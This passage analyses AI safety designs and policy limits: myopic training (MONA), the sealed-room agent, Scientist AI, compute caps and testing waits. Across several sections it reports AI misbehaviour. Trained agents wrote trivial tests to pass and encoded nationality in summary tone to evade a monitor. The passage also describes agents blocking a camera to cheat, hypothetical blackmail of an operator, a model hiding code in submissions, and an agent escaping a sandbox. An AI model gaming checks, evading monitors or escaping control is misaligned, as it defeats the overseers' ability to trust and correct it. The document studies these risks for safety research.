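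One result applies to agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. Suppose every agent within some margin of the best possible performance shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. If a small change to the setting creates such a state, the agent may go there and never shut down. A sleep mode or a nearly complete shutdown might be such a state for a shutdown-seeking AI.

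A second result applies to language models, even if they don't maximise any reward. Gunter and colleagues represent each input text as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. They prove a limit on how quickly the model's probability of shutting down can fall as that point moves. This could help developers who keep the model's inputs very close to the ones they tested.

Both results are about small changes to an agent's surroundings, and the first requires developers to know what the agent is optimising. Both results also allow an agent to resist shutdown for a while, provided it eventually shuts down. A new generation of models is a much larger change. Developers train the new models afresh, and these models have abilities that the old ones lacked, so developers would have to instil and test the willingness to stop all over again, at a level of capability where a mistake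 is more dangerous.

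## Does confining a system to short horizons or to prediction limit its reach?

Designers can limit how far ahead an agent looks, rather than give it a goal that favours stopping, or they can build a system that only makes predictions. An agent that values only the next hour's results gains nothing from a plan that takes a year to work, and a pure predictor has no goal for a plan to serve. Either approach could remove much of the reason for seeking power. But a horizon is fixed, so a more capable agent can do more within it. One research team, however, claims that its predictor would become safer as computing power grows. If that is right, it would be a negative coefficient, though only for one kind of danger.

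### Discounts, deadlines and short-sighted training

Myopia means optimising only for results within a short, fixed horizon. Designers can try to produce it with a discount factor, a hard time limit or a change to training, and these methods have different effects.

With a discount factor of γ per step, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This comes to 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so researchers speak of effective horizons of about 10 and 100 steps. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, though. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its value, so an agent would give up 1 point now for 200 points then. An agent capable enough to find very large rewards can therefore have reason to plan well past its effective horizon.

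A hard episode limit ends the task after a set number of steps, and rewards after that point don't count, however large. Within the episode, the agent still plans as far ahead as it can.

Myopic training limits the training process, not the agent. It strengthens or weakens each action based only on its immediate reward. The agent may still behave as though it had long-range plans. For example, language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

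### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a design with a hard episode limit and a locked door. The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 reward for every remaining step.

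The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has collected all the reward it optimizes for. Seizing a power station afterward would add nothing to that reward, even if the agent could work out exactly how to do it.

For this to work, the agent has to believe it. The agent might instead believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the cell, past rewards fit both beliefs. But the second belief would give the agent a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the cell.

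Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number below 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more units starts out about a million times less likely. They assume that models in which the agent's effects on the outside world can change its current reward need more memory, because such models have to keep track of the outside world while the door is shut. Under this assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually becomes and stays "unambitious", meaning that it plans with a model in which nothing it causes outside can affect its current reward. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some episodes to demonstrate.

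The proof also assumes that one of the agent's candidate models is exactly true and that nobody has tampered with the computer. To meet the first assumption, the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so no real computer could run it. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument for the period before the agent becomes unambitious. They expect that long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will have learned that an open door means no more reward.

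In one respect this design works like a negative coefficient. As the agent learns, its beliefs become more accurate, which gives it less reason to be ambitious. The room itself is only a cap, because it blocks every *known* way for information to escape, and a far more capable agent might discover others.

The agent also keeps its full incentive to influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues accept that it would aim for answers that look correct to the operator, whether or not they are. They don't consider this dangerous, since people could find the faults and adjust the system. That seems too optimistic, because an agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to avoid harming it. If it designed a convincing but faulty chemical plant, the harm would come after it had collected its reward.

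They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator typed in a high reward. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, but the agent might have arranged for an innocent-looking action to do so.

### Approval in place of results

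Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to keep the benefits of foresight without training an agent to do multi-step reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent takes several steps that together earn a high score in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the total reward that follows it. MONA uses only two numbers, both tied to the action itself:

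r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. The overseer judges how useful the step looks, without seeing what comes of it.
3. Training strengthens or weakens that step according to the immediate reward plus the approval.
4. Rewards from later steps never count towards it.

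Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer who checks only that the tests are correct gives 0.8 to both thorough and trivial tests. The program then scores 0.5 on the thorough tests or 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the sum of both scores, which is 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, that choice earns only the overseer's 0.8 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests, even though the overseer never noticed the problem.

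Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, giving both training methods the same feedback. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", since it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.

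In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change.

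The last experiment allowed longer plans. On a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to deliver only one. The agent could deliver both by first using one box to block the camera. The second box's point offset the penalty for 100 steps, and games lasted at most 50, so an agent that looked far enough ahead always scored higher by cheating. Agents that optimised one step at a time did not cheat, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When the overseer's approval was unreliable, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

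### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose steps make sense to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in one game by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it. Such an agent can still outperform humans, because judging a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers prove that if the overseer's approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

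The overseer also has to ignore how a step turns out, even though that is the most obvious source of feedback. In a variation on the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and approval was based on how well that decision scored. The cheating returned, because the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide correctly. Good approval is therefore harder to produce than a record of success or failure, because it has to depend on whether a step looks sensible.

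In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking. The case for using it has since become stronger. For instance, the code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its submissions to METR looks very much like part of a multi-step hack.

### How much can happen in one step?

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still look at the tests when writing its program and copy in the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that each step must be too short for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous. The longest safe step may be quite long for a weak agent but very short for one far beyond human ability, and they don't know how short.

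So the safe horizon shrinks as capability grows, but the actual horizon does not shrink with it. Suppose a harmful program would take a skilled person 40 hours to write, and each step lasts ten minutes. An agent that works at human speed needs 240 steps, and an overseer can object at any of them, but an agent that works 240 times as fast needs only one. Conversely, when the researchers in the grid experiment made the camera harder to block, agents could have a longer horizon without learning to cheat.

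Heat strengthens the feedback in a reactor automatically, but people have to keep shortening an AI agent's horizon as the agent becomes more capable. Each time, they have to notice that its capabilities have grown and estimate what it could now do in one step.

A defender of myopia can reply that the horizon doesn't need to shorten as an agent becomes more capable, because an agent with no reason to do harm won't do it. Thornley's formula for the gain from interfering with a shutdown button, (g − f)(U − P), supports this. If nothing after the present step matters to the agent, it values continuing no more than shutting down, so U − P is zero and the agent gains nothing from greater influence over the button. This argument is strong, and it is the main attraction of MONA because it doesn't require the overseer to recognise a scheme.

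MONA removes only the incentive to pursue rewards that come later. By MONA's own theorem, the agent keeps an incentive to control its approval for the present step. A more capable agent will be better at winning approval it doesn't deserve. The agent may also have goals that training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training and accept that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that MONA did not encourage. Removing the incentive is probably enough to stop ordinary reinforcement learning from *teaching* long schemes, but it is not enough to prevent the many harms that take a single step.

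### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system called Scientist AI with no goals on any timescale. The paper argues that an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities and have no preference for one state of the world over another.

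One part of the system, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. A theory's starting weight halves for every extra bit needed to write it down, and theories that fit the data well get more weight. The other part, a neural network called the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If the data included the sentence "this drug is safe", the system would learn that somebody wrote those words and then estimate separately whether the drug is safe. An ordinary language model learns to write as that person would, and may imitate the person's motives.

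Averaging across theories makes the system cautious. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it none. The average is 10 percent, so a rule that blocks anything above 1 percent would block the action. A system that used only the second theory would allow it.

### Does more computing power make it safer?

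The 2025 paper states that Scientist AI "becomes safer and more accurate with additional computing power", whereas current models become more prone to deception. The reasoning is that for any given data and starting weights, each question has one correct probability, and training reaches its best score only when the network gives that answer. A larger network that trains for longer gets closer to it. In the example above, a poorly trained network might overlook the harmful theory and report no risk, and more computing power makes that less likely. A network that always gave the correct answer would have no freedom to choose its answers for their effect on people.

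Bengio and colleagues claim a firm guarantee only with unlimited computing power. With less, they accept that the system may behave unexpectedly, and they would widen the safety margins to allow for this. The system also cannot detect a hazard that has left no trace in the data, however much computing power it has. Questions that rest on an impossible assumption have no single correct answer, so the system would have to reject them. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried the methods only on small, specialised theories.

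Even if the claim is right, it covers only the danger that the predictor itself misleads people. The paper acknowledges that a more accurate predictor would also give better answers to someone who wanted to build a weapon. The coefficient for misuse is therefore positive, meaning that the danger increases with the predictor's accuracy.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, even imperfect training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, they argue, a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster needed 20 such errors and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Training must not coordinate these errors, so it uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for what happens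 after people act on its answers.

The result depends on coordinated errors being rare, which the paper argues for but does not prove. The result does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it measures harm by what the data could reveal, so it would miss a danger the data failed to show. The method also needs a reliable way to separate claims from facts in the original text, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

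### Can goals arise within prediction?

A predictor affects the world whenever somebody acts on its answers. Suppose a bank is more likely to fail when people expect it to. If the predictor forecasts a 90 percent chance of failure, depositors take fright and the bank fails nine times out of ten. If it forecasts 5 percent, they are reassured and the bank fails one time in twenty. Both forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor trained to be accurate over the long run might even score better by making the world more predictable.

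The 2025 paper proposes asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, which leaves only one accurate forecast. The system would also start afresh with each question, with no memory in which to store a plan. This should work against self-fulfilling forecasts, but the user gets a forecast for a world in which nobody has read it.

A hidden goal might also be part of a theory. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely, since ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the start. They add that the network never has enough computing power for its predictions, so any computation used for plotting would make it less accurate. This second argument weakens as computing power grows, which is in tension with the claim that more computing power brings safety. The penalty for longer theories does not have this problem, and Bengio and colleagues say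 the whole question needs more work.

### Agents built from predictions

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. It queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The whole system then has a goal, even though the predictor still has none. The 2025 paper warns about this, and the 2026 paper says its guarantees do not rule it out.

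Both papers include plans for agents, with the predictor as a safeguard. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer of software compares the forecast with fixed safety thresholds to decide whether to allow the installation. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the system compares the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent. If answering would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 2.3, and the system withholds the answer if its limit is lower.

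This arrangement is a trip, with the predictor as its sensor. If the claim about computing power holds, the sensor would become more accurate as developers spent more on it, an advantage over most trips. But the guard has to be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so developers would have to keep improving it as agents improved. The owner also sets the threshold and can raise it when the guard blocks too much profitable work.

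### The demand for agents that work for days

Companies have strong reasons to want systems with long horizons, since a customer who can hand over several days' work will not want an agent that must finish within an hour. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems.

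This pressure affects the designs differently. The sealed room rules out most commercial work because the agent cannot affect anything outside it. Scientist AI could answer questions and guard other systems, but it could do a long job only if someone added a program around it. MONA conflicts least with demand, because its limit applies during training and the finished agent can run for days. However, the agent may miss successful strategies that its overseer would not have understood, and a competitor who trains on final results may find them.

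All of these limits are also easy to remove. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA with an adjustable horizon of M steps, and a developer who wants a higher score only has to increase M. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat unwillingness to accept the safety tax as one of the general ways safety techniques fail. Their extreme example is a rule to build only AI no more capable than that of 2010, which would prevent a catastrophe if developers followed it, but they would be unwilling to. Scientist AI also needs new training methods, and Dung and Mai say it would take substantial research to find out whether it can be combined with current ones.

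Dung and Mai also see value in keeping safer methods in reserve, so that developers can switch if current training starts to produce agents that resist shutdown. To switch, developers would have to recognise the problem in time and accept a loss in performance that their competitors might not accept.

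## Do limits on energy, compute and release tighten as AI grows more capable?

Short horizons and pure prediction depend on how developers train a model. Limits on electricity, chips and release are imposed from outside the model, so they can hold even if the training went wrong. But most of these limits stay where people set them, while better software gets more out of the same resources every year. A limit can tighten with capability only if people measure capability and enforce the limit accordingly, which makes it active control rather than self-limiting feedback. Growth needs no such control, because more capable AI earns money that buys more computing power, and faster progress means a developer who slows down loses more ground to competitors.

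### Machines built to run short

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed keeping an AI at or below human ability by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity. They estimated that the brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits, but argued that a safe machine should have far less storage, because 10 gigabytes would hold most of the compressed text of English Wikipedia. They suggested a limit of roughly 10 million bits. A model with 27 billion parameters, fairly small by current standards, takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, over 40,000 times that limit.

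One of their suggestions, that designers could make an AI take longer to choose when it has more options, looks a little like feedback. People already slow down this way, roughly in proportion to the number of bits in the choice. Under the same rule, an AI would take ten times as long to choose among 1,024 options as between two. But the delay grows with the complexity of a decision, not its danger, so an AI deciding whether to delete a database would face only the short delay for a choice between two options.

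Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that limiting the number of operations an AI can perform is not enough. The brain may not compute efficiently, so an AI might do more with each operation than a person does. It might also buy computing power online. They would try to stop it from rewriting itself, for instance by encrypting its code, and they say their design could never produce a safe superintelligence.

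Milder resource limits are now routine. People who run agents commonly set a maximum number of steps, tokens, minutes or dollars, and the surrounding program ends the run when the agent reaches it. Operators can cap each chip's power, and a data centre cannot draw more electricity than its grid connection carries. The operator can usually raise these caps by changing a setting or paying for more.

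Controls built into the chips would be harder to change. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should track AI chips much as they track uranium, and describes adding location checks to a chip's firmware as a fairly tractable engineering problem. A more ambitious idea, still only a proposal, is a chip that needs a temporary licence to run. A regulator might sign a licence for 30 days, after which the chip would slow down or stop unless a new one arrived. This limit would take effect if nobody did anything, whereas an ordinary safety trip has to detect a problem first. But the licence runs down at the same rate whatever the chip is computing, and a system that escaped control just after a renewal would have 30 days left.

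### What a frozen cap allows

Some caps, such as spending limits, loosen as token prices fall, even if nobody changes them. At $10 per million tokens, a budget of $50 buys an agent 5 million tokens. If the price falls to $2.50, the same budget buys 20 million, and they may come from a better model.

The same effect appears on a larger scale in training. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that by 2026 it took one 700th as much training to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019. The requirement fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year on average (700^(1/7) ≈ 2.55). The researchers add that a fuller measure would also count other abilities and allow for differences between small and large models.

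Suppose a government had frozen the computing power that developers may use for one training run. The table converts better algorithms into the equivalent gain in computing power, then into points on Epoch AI's index, at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain. The slower estimate, a 1.5-fold gain per year for small models, may be the better guide because a cap would rule out ever larger training runs.

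| Years after the freeze | Worth of the same compute, at 2.5 times a year | Index points gained | Worth of the same compute, at 1.5 times a year | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 6 | 1.5 times | 3 |
| 3 | 17 times | 18 | 3.4 times | 8 |
| 7 | 700 times | 43 | 17 times | 18 |

Under a frozen cap, developers could repeat the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 in under three years on the faster estimate and in about six on the slower one. The cap slows progress by removing the part that comes from larger training runs, but this effect doesn't get stronger as capability rises.

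To keep capability level, a cap on computing power would have to fall by 61 percent a year on the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, or 33 percent on the slower. If a regulator lowered the cap by 33 percent a year while algorithms improved 2.5-fold annually, effective computing power would still grow by 70 percent a year. To set the right schedule, the regulator would therefore need to measure how fast algorithms are improving, and developers hold most of the data. A cap on electricity would be even looser, because chips are improving too.

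Scarcity can limit AI growth without a regulator, because demand for computing power raises its price. Suppose the price rises in proportion to how much AI companies buy, and they keep buying until another unit would cost more than it earns. If a unit earns $1 an hour, they might stop at 100 units. If better AI raises that to $2 an hour, they buy more, which drives up the price until they stop at 200.

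This is self-limiting feedback on purchases, and it works without anyone deciding to restrain AI. However, the more capable AI still ends up with twice as much computing power as before. High prices also encourage companies to build power stations and chip factories, which eventually bring prices down. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to constrain computing power, so scarcity could slow AI progress considerably, though it would not target dangerous uses in particular.

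### Limiting the result instead of the resources

A regulator could avoid the problem of better algorithms by limiting a model's performance, regardless of the resources used to train it. Without being revised, a limit set at GPT-2's level of text prediction would have allowed 1/700 as much training compute in 2026 as in 2019.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes something like this. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a score for predicting text, as a shared measure, as Pachocki had earlier that month.

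The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code that it keeps out of training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so the models' uncertainty about each token fell from roughly that of choosing among 2.7 equally likely candidates to that of choosing among 2.1.

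Because such a small change in the score can reflect such a large change in ability, developers have a reason to manipulate the score. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, they can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the test. Suppose the minimum allowed loss is 0.76 and a new model reaches 0.75. If a different test format adds 0.02, the model measures 0.77 and passes, although it is no weaker. Outsiders would struggle to catch this, because each company measures loss on its own private code. They can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling, but they can't tell whether both companies have stopped at the same point.

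Models can also improve a great deal without their loss changing, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov infers from a similar pattern in open models that capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The cap may slow progress even less than that, because Kaplan expects it to cause a shift towards reinforcement learning.

Kaplan still considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Anthropic would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would close the most obvious gaps. But each of these measures is a sensor, and a model good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding this ability from a test.

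Altman said the proposed limits could also rise over time, as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This may be sensible policy, but it is the opposite of a limit that tightens as AI grows more capable. If developers use AI to do the safety research, a more capable model could help to raise its own limits. That would be dangerous if the model made the new safeguards look convincing without making them work.

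Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little unfair, since the proposal would require a developer without adequate safeguards to stop. But until someone specifies the missing details, each developer would decide for itself when it had to stop.

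Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation through which countries could slow frontier AI development when safety work falls behind. No international body has that power yet.

### Rules that follow the model's behaviour

Some company rules already hold back models that do badly in safety tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. In both cases, more capable AI led to a delay through an incident or a failed test.

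These delays were trips, because they depended on OpenAI noticing a problem and deciding to act on it. In the case of the sandbox escape, the problem had already happened. The delays were also temporary, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Passing better tests is a good reason to release a model, but it means the rule delayed capability without reducing it.

A rule could tighten more predictably if it specified in advance how much testing a stronger model needs. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. It would work as follows:

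1. A developer saves a copy of a model during training and sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies that exact copy.
2. For the required number of days, the developer may use the copy only for safety testing.
3. The developer may go on training the model in the meantime.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release a named copy early to deal with a specific incident.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any copy was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because they would add up. The proposal would still allow training, because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer copies for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate, producing a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

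Of these rules, this one is the closest to a cap that tightens with capability. It still depends on someone to define "substantially more capable", an auditor developers can't deceive, and a legislature willing to lengthen the wait.

The main objection to any rule of this kind is that it depends on those judgements. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says that disputed decisions about blocking models look unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland was writing, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap takes less judgement to enforce, but like every fixed cap it becomes looser as algorithms improve. Regulators therefore face a trade-off between a limit that is easy to check and one that adjusts to the danger. They could use both,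 with a compute cap as a backstop in case the tests miss something.

### Seventy-five more days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a speed limit as one of his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Lifland quotes the proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

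In Burtsev's model, where a lead grows at about ln R / τ when research is fast, the wait lengthens the delay τ. With a reproduction number R of 1.5 and a cycle of half a year:

without the wait: 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81 a year

with 75 more days: 0.405 / (0.5 + 75/365) = 0.57 a year

The table gives the result for other waiting periods. One of them, nine months, comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggested allowing only models trained at least that long ago to work on AI research.

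| Added wait | Total delay (years) | Growth rate of the lead (per year) | Months for the lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.81 | 10.3 |
| 14 days | 0.54 | 0.75 | 11.0 |
| 60 days | 0.66 | 0.61 | 13.6 |
| 75 days | 0.71 | 0.57 | 14.5 |
| 90 days | 0.75 | 0.54 | 15.3 |
| 9 months | 1.25 | 0.32 | 25.6 |

The rate is positive in every row. A longer delay divides ln R by a larger number, which brings the rate closer to zero but cannot change its sign. If R were below 1, a lead would fade with or without the wait, but slightly more slowly with it.

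*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the wait as "a control rod". The comparison is not quite right, because a control rod lowers the multiplication factor, whereas the wait leaves R unchanged and makes each generation last longer, as delayed neutrons do. The longer generations help only if somebody uses the extra time to act. The wait could lower R indirectly if testing persuaded a developer to withhold a model, because AI would then help less in building the next generation.

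A fixed wait also reduces growth by a larger share as AI speeds up the rest of the cycle. It cuts the growth rate by 29 percent when the rest of the cycle takes six months, and by 45 percent when AI has shortened the rest to three months. Even if AI reduced the rest to nothing, a lead could double no faster than about every four months at an R of 1.5. The wait therefore becomes a tighter limit without anyone revising it, though somebody still has to enforce it.

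A rise in R can cancel the benefit of a longer wait. Suppose R is 1.5 under a 10-day wait, which gives a growth rate of 0.77 a year. If R then rises to 2, the rate reaches 0.93 even with a 90-day wait, and holding it at 0.77 would take a wait of about 147 days. A regulator following annawang's schedule from 10 to 90 days would then see growth speed up despite the tighter rule.

More detailed simulations also find modest delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only 126 days, because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. These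 delays are all shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company continues it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with Amodei offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

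Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore. In Lifland's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so developers recover most of the lost progress when training starts. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the model harder to steal.

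### Revenue and rivals

AI revenue works against all of these limits. It pays for more computing power and data, which Cunningham and colleagues think could relieve the bottlenecks on progress. On Epoch AI's index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If each such gain doubles a developer's revenue, and the developer spends a constant share of revenue on training, it can afford to keep doubling its compute. If each gain adds less revenue, it still pays for growth, but in progressively smaller steps. Chips and power stations take time to build, which slows this loop, while investors who lend against future revenue speed it up.

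Revenue can also loosen a cap directly. The more a company earns from AI, the more it has to gain from raising an agent's budget, buying a bigger grid connection or lobbying against a rule. Keeping a limit may cost the company little at first but billions once AI grows from a minor product into its whole business.

Competition has a similar effect, because a developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals. If a developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 75 days while the rival keeps going, it ends up 15 days behind. It also loses more ground when progress is faster. If the best models gain 10 index points a year, a 75-day wait means forgoing about 2 points, and if they gain 20, about 4. A developer is therefore under most pressure to skip the wait when AI is advancing fastest, which is when the wait would be most useful.

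Both companies acknowledge the competitive pressure. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Pachocki also says that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an earlier essay from September, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

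Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says soon become much more interested in it. This could well spread practices that take little effort, but it is less likely to spread a long wait, because a developer that waits loses its lead. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself but proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone, which suggests that waiting is much harder for a company acting alone.

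If a law bound every American developer, a company that slowed down would lose much less ground to American rivals, but it could still fall behind foreign ones. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

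Rivalry between states could produce a limit that tightens with capability, because the more threatening an AI project became, the more reason rival states would have to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

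The threat of sabotage by rival countries would limit AI development only through human decisions, since they would have to detect a project, judge how dangerous it was and choose to attack. They might overlook a danger that built up gradually in commercial products, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the threat more stable through clear rules of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. Without such measures, a country that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress and finish before anyone could stop it.
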